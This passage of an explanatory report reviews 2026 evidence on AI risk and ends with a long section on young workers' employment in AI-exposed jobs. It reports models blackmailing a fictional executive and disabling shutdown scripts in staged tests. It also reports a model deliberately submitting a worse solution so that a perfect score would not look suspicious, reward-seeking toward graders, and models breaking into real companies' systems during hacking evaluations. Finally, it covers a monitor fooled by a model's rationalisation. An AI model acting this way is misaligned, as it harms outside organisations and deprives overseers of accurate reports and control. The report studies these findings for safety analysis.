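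Later versions of o3 might have learned the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so recalled them more often. The researchers examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately explained the trend. Later versions may also have found the documents about graders more believable because they had spent longer under real graders. The flat results for the other pairs do not rule this out, since none involved a grader.

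The study covers one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the versions it tested lacked the safety training that a released model gets. For a course project, a researcher who writes as vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* reports no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean a poor set-up. But the failed replication is a reason to doubt Meinke's claim that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

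If the o3 result is right, it supports the second premise, because the late versions had acquired an aim that OpenAI did not intend. It offers little support for the third, because money and long-term survival are less useful to a model that seeks a high score on its current task than to one with plans for the next decade. Højmark and colleagues suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to take over the scoring process, or that a model might please its grader to protect some other aim. Their method cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means, and they did not test for attempts to gain power.

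### Whether varied training makes it worse

Developers usually train a model on more varied tasks to keep it from learning an unintended goal. A program that has only seen a coin at the right-hand end of a game level may learn to run right instead of to get the coin, and moving the coin around corrects this. But more varied training might also encourage reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts. A trick that works on only one type of task gets about 1,000 chances to earn a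 reward if there are 10 types, but only about 10 chances if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader will reward could help in all 10,000 attempts either way, so more variety increases reward-seeking's advantage over narrow tricks.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a separate equation for the same kind of process, borrowing ideas from population genetics:

gain in a behaviour's weight per batch = κη × π × Ā

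Here κη is a constant for the training method, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is how much better than average those attempts score. With invented numbers, a habit that appears in half of all attempts and scores 0.2 above average gains 0.1 × κη, while a trick that appears in 1% of attempts and scores 2 above average gains only 0.02 × κη. Training can therefore strengthen a common habit faster than a rare trick that scores far higher, at least at first. The report found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but that some behaviours became much more or less common during training.

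Starting frequency also matters in the toy model described in the blog post *Physics of RL*, though reward-seeking could take over even if it was very rare at the start, if training was varied enough. This confirms that the reasoning is consistent, but a toy model cannot show that large models behave the same way.

Doing the task as the developers intended also works in many environments, as long as the graders are accurate. Training on varied tasks should therefore favour honest work as well as reward-seeking, and would give reward-seeking an advantage mainly where graders make mistakes that a model can predict. A direct test would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 types of task, with equal computing power and equally flawed graders. A grader gap that stayed flat or shrank as variety increased would be strong evidence against the prediction. The Olmo experiment compared a model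 before and after training without changing how varied the training was, so its result is not strong evidence against the prediction.

### The staged scenarios of 2025

Before these measurements, the best-known evidence of misalignment came from staged scenarios. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had models act as office agents in fictional companies, and told them that the company was about to replace them or that its goals now conflicted with their own. Some models blackmailed an invented executive or leaked documents, although nobody had asked them to. In other tests, models disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task, sometimes despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. This behavior resembles what the third premise describes, but the researchers had often removed most of the harmless ways for a model to reach its goal.

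In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research, comparing it with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of those projects, later reviewed the recordings and concluded that the chimpanzee Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers in both fields were too quick to see human traits in their subjects, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

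The criticism about anecdotes most weakens claims about how often models misbehave. Measuring a rate takes many runs and a comparison, such as the same scenario without the threat of replacement. The criticism about human traits matters less for safety, because a leaked document does the same damage whether the agent "wanted" to leak it or was continuing a familiar story about a treacherous robot. The explanation does matter for predicting behavior, since a model that is continuing a story may behave differently in an office that doesn't resemble the story.

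Højmark and colleagues answer much of this criticism. They define reward-seeking as a measurable change in behaviour, compare opposite conditions, and label their most striking transcripts as cherry-picked. In one, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

Newer models have also shown signs of reward-seeking in ordinary training and testing. According to evidence Højmark and colleagues collected from developers' reports, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs that the model was tracking a grader in about 5% of sampled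 episodes, even where the task did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its score, which is better evidence than monitoring alone that the representation affects what the model does.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects someone to check. It may also treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game in which blackmail is the expected move. If q is the share of tests that the model recognises, then

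measured rate of misbehaviour = q × rate in recognised tests + (1 − q) × rate when it thinks the situation is real.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model recognises 80% of tests as tests. If it never misbehaves in those but does so in 5% of situations it takes to be real, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%, a fifth of the true rate. If it instead misbehaves in 20% of the tests it recognises, because it is playing along with the scenario, and in only 1% of situations it takes to be real, the measured rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2%, about 16 times the true rate.

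Researchers could count only the runs in which a model shows no sign of recognising the test. But the Opus 4.8 result suggests that a model can recognise that it is being graded without writing anything about it, and the scenarios that a model doesn't recognise as tests may differ from the rest in other ways.

Højmark and colleagues saw models try to guess what a test was looking for when the task stated the grader's preference. One model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that. Another decided that the grader's preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. At least the first model was trying to please a grader, although the models' choices alone would suggest that they were serving users or developers.

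This is the main reason the researchers trained the false information into o3 instead of writing it in the task. They searched the models' output for doubts about the implanted information and found no clear examples. A more capable model might notice that someone had altered what it knows and then hide its usual behaviour, so the method may not work for long.

Reward-seeking makes models' ability to recognise tests a bigger problem, because a model that aims to please graders has a reason to do well on safety tests however it would behave elsewhere. Reward-seeking also makes safety training harder to assess. In an earlier study of training against covert misbehaviour, by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, the improvement carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

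Models also misjudge whether they are being tested. They sometimes reason about graders that do not exist, and an agent that mistakes a real computer system for part of a test could do damage.

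## Models that broke into real systems during tests

Before releasing models, AI companies test how well they can hack, usually on an isolated mock network. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of such a network and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems.

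Meta and Google later confirmed cases too. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported Google's, which affected three companies, in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Anthropic has published much more detail about its own cases, so most of what follows concerns Claude.

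### What the Claude models did

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden data. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the connection had been left open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses to block hacking in released models, because it wanted to measure what Claude could do without them.

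| Model | How it treated signs that the systems were real | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained the signs away | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database |
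| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a copy, and stopped when it realised the mistake | Broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Mythos 5 published its software on PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python packages. PyPI removed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them, which limited the damage.

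Anthropic began its review on July 23 and found the first three incidents the next day. Staff found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. These cases might still be unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the number of published incidents is probably lower than the true number.

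### The signs that Mythos 5 ignored

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. It tried to find money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email account. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

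Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real by showing separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so in its written reasoning for only about 1%.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model had committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published, almost none did, even though the evidence that real systems could be affected had grown stronger.

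This looks like rationalisation, but a model's answers to questions about its actions are unreliable evidence of why it acted. The model also acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that no operator would read its answer, and 13% otherwise.

### Misconfiguration or recklessness

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The company itself had given the models false information, and their task was to attack. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar also treated the incidents mainly as a containment problem that decades-old security practices could have prevented.

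According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic defended this reading in a letter to Congress and later retreated from it. By September, the company had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

If the false belief caused the break-ins, a model should stop once it has good evidence that its target is real, and should behave well in tests that describe its situation correctly. If recklessness caused them, a model should often continue despite such evidence, even when nobody has misinformed it. Models with different training should also differ in how often they cause harm.

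Anthropic tested the first prediction by rerunning Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. Adding realistic details, such as genuine-looking security certificates, raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, the same as without those details. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

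The false belief mattered, because the attack stopped when the belief was removed completely. But a careful person would stop without being certain that the target was real, just as they would not fire a gun at a stranger if they thought there was a one-in-ten chance it was loaded. Mythos 5 went ahead in many reruns where it had just written that the target might be real.

A separate incident is even harder to blame on misconfiguration, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

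Comparisons between models also support the second reading. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, though it could not identify a single cause. Before doing harm, the newer models always stated that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so the 30% figure could overstate how often they would harm a real target. OpenAI's models show similar behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model invented identities and inserted malicious code into simulated software projects.

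Both causes were necessary for the four incidents, and sealing the network would have prevented all of them. Recklessness is more worrying for the future, because most useful agents need internet access. Clearer instructions may not be enough either. When the researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the named systems, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns, but it stopped in only 40% when they placed the same reminder three steps earlier. The original run lasted almost 1,900 steps.

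These incidents were not attempts by a model to escape human control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence in the four incidents. One model looked for money to buy a phone number, which is a small example of instrumental convergence, but it needed the number only to finish its exercise.

An AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss an incident even when the model conceals nothing. Anthropic tested whether such a monitor would have caught the incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated. Anthropic says the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. These checks used attacks that the company already knew about, so they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle an unfamiliar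 one.

### How often it happens

The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The institute's rate was nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The rates differ so much because the institute ran one exercise 43 times with the internet open, while the 141,006 runs are the ones in which Anthropic initially believed that Claude could have reached the internet. In most of those, the model may never have had a reason to try.

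Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use, in which the safeguards are on and nobody has told the model to attack something. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in those conditions. That is plausible, but the company's pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave this badly in an exercise.

### METR's review of the risk

In August, Anthropic published a general assessment of how likely its models were to cause a catastrophe. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the assessment rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for this rating: the models probably can't do much serious harm covertly, known misalignment is unlikely to be catastrophic, severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

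METR's best guess was that the rating was right. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. Leaving out many complications, the argument multiplies three chances, each assuming the one before it:

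risk = chance the models could cause a catastrophe × chance they would try × chance the safeguards fail

With made-up values of 2%, 10% and 30%, the risk is 0.06%. If the models improve until the first value is 50%, and the other two stay the same, the risk is 1.5%, or 25 times as high. More capable models would probably also be better at getting past safeguards, which would raise the risk further. An assessment that relies mostly on the first value can therefore be out of date when the next model is released.

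Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claims had the kind of weakness that would worry a reviewer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that nobody has an established method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

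Anthropic had already conceded part of this in its report, which lists as a limitation that the models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The remaining disagreement is about how much confidence such a report can justify. METR's review also has limits, since the reviewers called it relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

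### Hacking ability by December

Six weeks after METR's review, AISI published results that show how quickly models can gain abilities they lacked. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months building a much harder simulated network, called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

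AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the target in the Zero Energy cyber test in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

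The models were helped by having their safeguards off, an undefended network, and a setup error that gave them extra access at the start. Anthropic's argument depends most on the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing, and Zero Energy measures a different ability. METR also judged Anthropic's models as of July, not OpenAI's as of November. The results therefore do not refute METR's conclusion, but they are a good reason not to apply it to newer models.

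### Handing AI research to AI

A company could also lose control without a break-in if it delegated so much work to AI that its staff no longer understood or directed that work. This would matter most in AI research, because models that do the research help shape their successors.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Infobae reported in October, in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If reading an engineer's daily code took ten minutes in 2024, it would now take over seven and a half hours. Engineers must skip most of it or have AI check it, unless they spend nearly all day reading. Progress has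 not necessarily grown as much as the amount of code, because a model can write a long program where a short one would do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for customers. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI could do alone.

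Outsiders have little chance to check how fast AI R&D is accelerating. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

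### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control by delegating to AI, even if no AI system ever rebels. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them: companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people. Competition still pushes each institution to delegate, since those that hold back fall behind. People normally use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for a government that regulates companies, but this stops working if all institutions come to depend less on people at the same time.

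A common objection is that people can keep power without doing the work. Shareholders control companies they have never worked for, and pensioners vote. If AI systems do what their owners ask, the owners can ask to be warned when things are going wrong and then change course. On this view, the theory holds only if AI is misaligned or people fail to coordinate, and people should work on those problems directly.

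Kulveit and colleagues could answer that shareholders and pensioners rely on courts and governments to enforce their rights, and that those institutions currently depend on a working population. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the rights would disappear. Governments that live off oil revenue need taxpayers less. Some of them treat their citizens badly, but Norway has remained a democracy.

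The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI support the theory's claims about speed and competition. Anthropic has argued publicly that "you can't do safety from second place", according to the list that Mowshowitz reproduces. The theory predicts this reasoning from a company that worries about delegation but continues it anyway. The figures don't support the theory's larger claim that institutions will stop serving people, because two companies' research departments are a tiny part of society and their managers still decide what the models work on.

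But there are already signs that companies are delegating oversight to AI as well as research. Anthropic used AI to do much of the search for incidents in its transcripts and to grade many of the follow-up experiments. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain its training. There may be no alternative to using AI when there are hundreds of millions of transcripts to check, but the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account shows how one model's mistake can mislead the model checking it.

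### OpenAI's pauses

Companies have stopped work when they chose to, which is the clearest evidence against a present loss of control. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on August 18, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Cotra notes that Anthropic also slowed its reinforcement learning to improve safety.

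These pauses count as control under either definition of loss of control in the first section. People decided to stop, the work stopped, and it resumed when they allowed it. The pauses were also easy cases, because nothing suggests that the models resisted and the longest pause lasted two weeks.

The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts a different failure, in which a company could stop its models but feels unable to. Anthropic's safety policy has moved in that direction. Mowshowitz reports that the latest version drops Anthropic's earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show the risk is acceptable, and that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

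Stopping will probably also disrupt companies more as they delegate more of their research to AI. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. A company could measure its dependence by having some teams work without AI for a week and comparing their progress with that of similar teams that keep using it. If the teams without AI made almost no progress, a long pause that included the research models would be much harder to choose than the pauses in August and September.

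## Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI

A company that delegates more work to AI may hire fewer people. Many economists expect this to affect people at the start of their careers first. New staff often do standard tasks, such as summarising documents or answering routine customer questions, and current models can do many of these. Beginners also rely heavily on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, which language models learn from text. Experienced staff have more tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. However, AI could also help beginners by giving them expertise they lack, and it is unclear from theory alone which effect is larger.

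The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), in which three Stanford University economists used payroll records to follow millions of American workers. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026.

### How the payroll study works

The records come from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used only firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. This restriction keeps new ADP customers from being counted as job growth, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. The results were similar when the researchers included those firms. Job titles were missing for about 30% of the sample, and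 the researchers filled in what they could from the same person's records in other months.

They scored each occupation's AI exposure with ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had produced with GPT-4. The ratings cover the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, an American database of jobs. A task counts as 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, as ½ if this would require extra software, and otherwise as 0. In an invented example, an occupation has 20 equally important tasks, of which 6 count as 1 and 8 count as ½:

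exposure = (6 × 1 + 8 × ½) ÷ 20 = 0.5

The researchers then sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Software developers are in the top fifth, and many manual and cleaning jobs are in the bottom fifth. The score does not measure whether employers use AI for these tasks. But the researchers repeated the analysis with five other exposure measures, and with each one, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10–13%.

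### The six facts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise their results as six facts:

1. AI has not caused widespread job losses that are visible in the data. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
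3. The gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.
5. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, not to support their own work.
6. Employment has changed much more than base pay.

The 19% compares two groups of young workers. Employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three:

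0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below

The number of young people in exposed jobs fell by 11% between 2022 and 2026. It would have risen by 10% if these jobs had grown like the others, so it was 19% lower in 2026 than it would have been. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss.

Some of that growth may come from young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. If half of the 10% growth did, the comparison figure would be 1.05 and the gap would shrink to 15%. The gap is also small relative to the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in exposed occupations in 2022. The missing 21 jobs per 100 are therefore at most 0.21 × 0.57 × 0.10 ≈ 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

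Reduced hiring can shrink a young workforce quickly without any layoffs. Suppose a firm has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, and 40% of them leave or turn 26 every year. If it hires 36 replacements a year instead of the usual 40, it has 96 young workers after one year, about 92 after three, and eventually 90. A count of layoffs would miss this decline. In the ADP data, the rate at which young workers left their firms fell after 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth.

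The fifth fact is the researchers' most direct evidence that AI is involved. They used Anthropic's records of which tasks people give Claude, and whether Claude does the task for the user or helps the user do it. For each standard deviation increase in automation in an occupation, employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was under 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Using Claude for help with tasks had no such link with job losses, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

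### Why the headline rose from 13% to 19%

The August 2025 version reported a 13% decline, which is not directly comparable with the new figure. It came from a statistical model that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, to allow for firms that were cutting back on all workers. The new figure is a simple comparison of growth rates. By that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened by 4 points since then.

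The within-firm results have become less certain. When the researchers reran the model with a better method of assigning occupations and the original rules for including firms, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11% to 5%, and a 5% decline could be due to chance. The estimate for the next fifth changed little, from 10% to 12%. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, concedes that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

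### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table shows, for two panels of firms, how many percentage points lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
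| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 (borderline) | 5.9 (could be chance) |
| All three | 8.0 (could be chance) | 5.1 (could be chance) |

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates can reduce hiring. But jobs with high AI exposure tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changed the gap, which also kept widening after rates had peaked. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and is based mostly on goods-producing industries, so it may not reflect how the 2022 increases affected office work.

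Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A 2022 tax change also made software development more expensive by ending the immediate deduction of its costs. Neither can explain much of the gap, because excluding computer occupations left it essentially unchanged and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller.

Beginners are harder to train remotely, so employers may prefer experienced staff for jobs that people do from home, many of which are also exposed to AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring in data from online professional profiles. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP data, AI exposure predicted the decline and remote work did not. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such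 as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work therefore can't explain the whole pattern in the ADP data, but the conflict between the two datasets remains unresolved. According to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York considers remote work a driving force behind graduate unemployment.

**Education.** Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree cuts the gap by half or more. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But AI may also affect graduates because it is good at what they learned, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The researchers therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range. Education does not explain the whole gap, because exposed occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers had a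 degree also lost young workers. The effects of education and AI exposure are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

**Trends before ChatGPT.** During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI rose relative to the least exposed occupations, by about 13 points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if this fall were only a return to normal, it would have stopped in late 2022, when the 13-point gain was gone, but relative employment fell another 17 points.

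That is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but the speed of the decline does not point to ChatGPT:

mid-2020 to November 2022: 13 points ÷ 29 months ≈ 0.45 points a month

November 2022 to June 2026: 17 points ÷ 43 months ≈ 0.40 points a month

The decline did not speed up after ChatGPT came out. AI could have started driving the decline just as the pandemic's effect ended, but a slower change that began before 2022 would also fit the data.

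Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their facts descriptive, not causal. This is right, because adjusting for education changes the results considerably and the decline began early.

### Why payrolls and surveys differ

The gap is much smaller in national surveys. In the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, young people's employment grew 2.2 percentage points less between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The difference in the ADP data for the same years was 13.2 points.

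The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the differences were 21 and 23 points. Their results are furthest apart for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing 25 points more in the most exposed occupations and ADP shows it growing 7 points less.

ADP's sample has too many large firms and few with under ten employees. If young people moved to small businesses or start-ups, ADP's data would show a loss that did not exist nationally. The survey is also imperfect because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which affected how many people each respondent represents in 2024. Counting respondents without these weights widens the survey's gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's 19%. ADP's figure is therefore not a reliable national estimate.

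In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (January 2026), Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a similar pattern on a smaller scale in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. The employment share of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed third of occupations had fallen from 16.4% to 15.5% since November 2022. They calculated that even if everyone affected had become unemployed, this would have raised the national unemployment rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

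They also found no increase in young people losing exposed jobs. Instead, fewer people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the labour force, for example from university. This supports the ADP finding that the change is in hiring.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

If firms are hiring fewer beginners, unemployment among new graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey for June, July and August 2026, among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled in education. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers.

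TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports an unemployment rate of 7.3% for recent college graduates, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. The rate had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate but showed no significant increase in 2026. The researchers found some evidence that unemployment was linked to remote work.

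This is good evidence against a sudden surge in graduate unemployment in 2026, but weaker evidence against a gradual effect, because three of the four earlier summers came after ChatGPT's release. The rate was one point lower in 2022, the only summer before the release, but the job market was unusually strong then. Other periods can also give a different impression. The Stanford research institute SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

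The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the cause of rising unemployment among young graduates, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI. This argument is reasonable, but graduates who cannot find office work may take jobs that people without degrees would otherwise have had. Unemployment could then rise in both groups even if AI directly affected only graduates.

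Employment in exposed jobs can fall a lot while unemployment hardly moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 93 of 100 recent graduates have jobs, 50 of them in exposed occupations, and 7 are unemployed. Exposed employers then cut those 50 jobs to 40 by hiring less. Of the 10 graduates who miss out, 6 find other work, 3 stop looking or return to university, and 1 becomes unemployed:

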